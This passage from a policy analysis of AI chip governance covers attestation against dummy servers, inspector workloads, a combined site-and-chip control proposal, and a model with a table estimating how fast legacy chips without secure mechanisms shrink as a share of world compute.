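Attestation would make inspectors harder to fool. With the alleged dummy servers described earlier, inspectors could have asked each machine for a signed reply, which an empty case with a copied serial number could not produce. They would still have to check that the reply came from the machine in front of them and not from another one over the network.

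Regular location checks would also let inspectors visit less often. If one visit a year were enough instead of four, covering 700 sites might take about 11 inspectors instead of 42. Some of the time saved would be spent investigating chips that had stopped responding for innocent reasons. If 1 percent of 31 million chips failed to respond on a given day, there would be 310,000 cases to investigate. The Chip Security Act's committee text allows time to check or repair a mechanism before an owner has to report a failure, which should remove many of these cases.

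Barnett recommends combining site controls and chip controls for future sales. New chips would have to prove their location to work, and governments would limit direct sales to small buyers in favor of cloud access. The hospital might keep its 32 H100s but rent when it needed more. Small clusters would become less common as old equipment wore out, without anyone having to move a server. But owners would depend more on cloud companies, which brings problems of price and access.

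### How long would site control be needed?

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a secure mechanism. Let *g* be the factor by which the world's total computing capacity grows each year, and *r* the share of the remaining legacy capacity that owners retire each year. After *t* years, the legacy share is:

((1 − *r*) ÷ *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to the figures from Epoch AI and Li given earlier. If owners retire a fifth of their old chips each year, the share after two years is:

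(0.8 ÷ 2.6)<sup>2</sup> = 0.095, or 9.5 percent

The table assumes the change happened in mid-2026 and starts from the 31 million H100-equivalents that existed then. It also shows a slower case, because shortages of power or money could hold back growth.

| Years after the change | Legacy capacity left (million H100-equivalents) | Share if capacity grows 2.6-fold a year | Share if it grows 1.5-fold a year |
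|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25 | 31% | 53% |
| 2 | 20 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 16 | 2.9% | 15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 4.3% |

Chips without secure mechanisms can be dangerous even if they are a small share of the total. After five years of fast growth, they would make up only 0.3 percent of the world's capacity, but that would still be 10 million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand of these, gathered in one place, could reach the MIRI draft's limit in little more than a day. Better training methods would also let each old chip do more.

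The date when manufacturers start building controls into chips matters at least as much as the rate of retirement. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 130 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 1.5-fold a year, it would reach about the same total by the end of 2029, when the longest estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers ends. If manufacturers had not changed their designs before the stock reached that size, all of it would be legacy chips, and there would be about four times as much hardware to retrofit or keep under inspection as in mid-2026.

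If nobody retrofitted the chips that existed in mid-2026, and one-fifth of the remaining chips were lost each year, 3.3 million H100-equivalents would be left after ten years. That is about as many as everyone outside China and the seven largest owners held at the end of 2025. Many commercial owners would replace their chips sooner, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. But an owner hiding chips might be unable to buy new ones and would have good reason to keep the old ones running.
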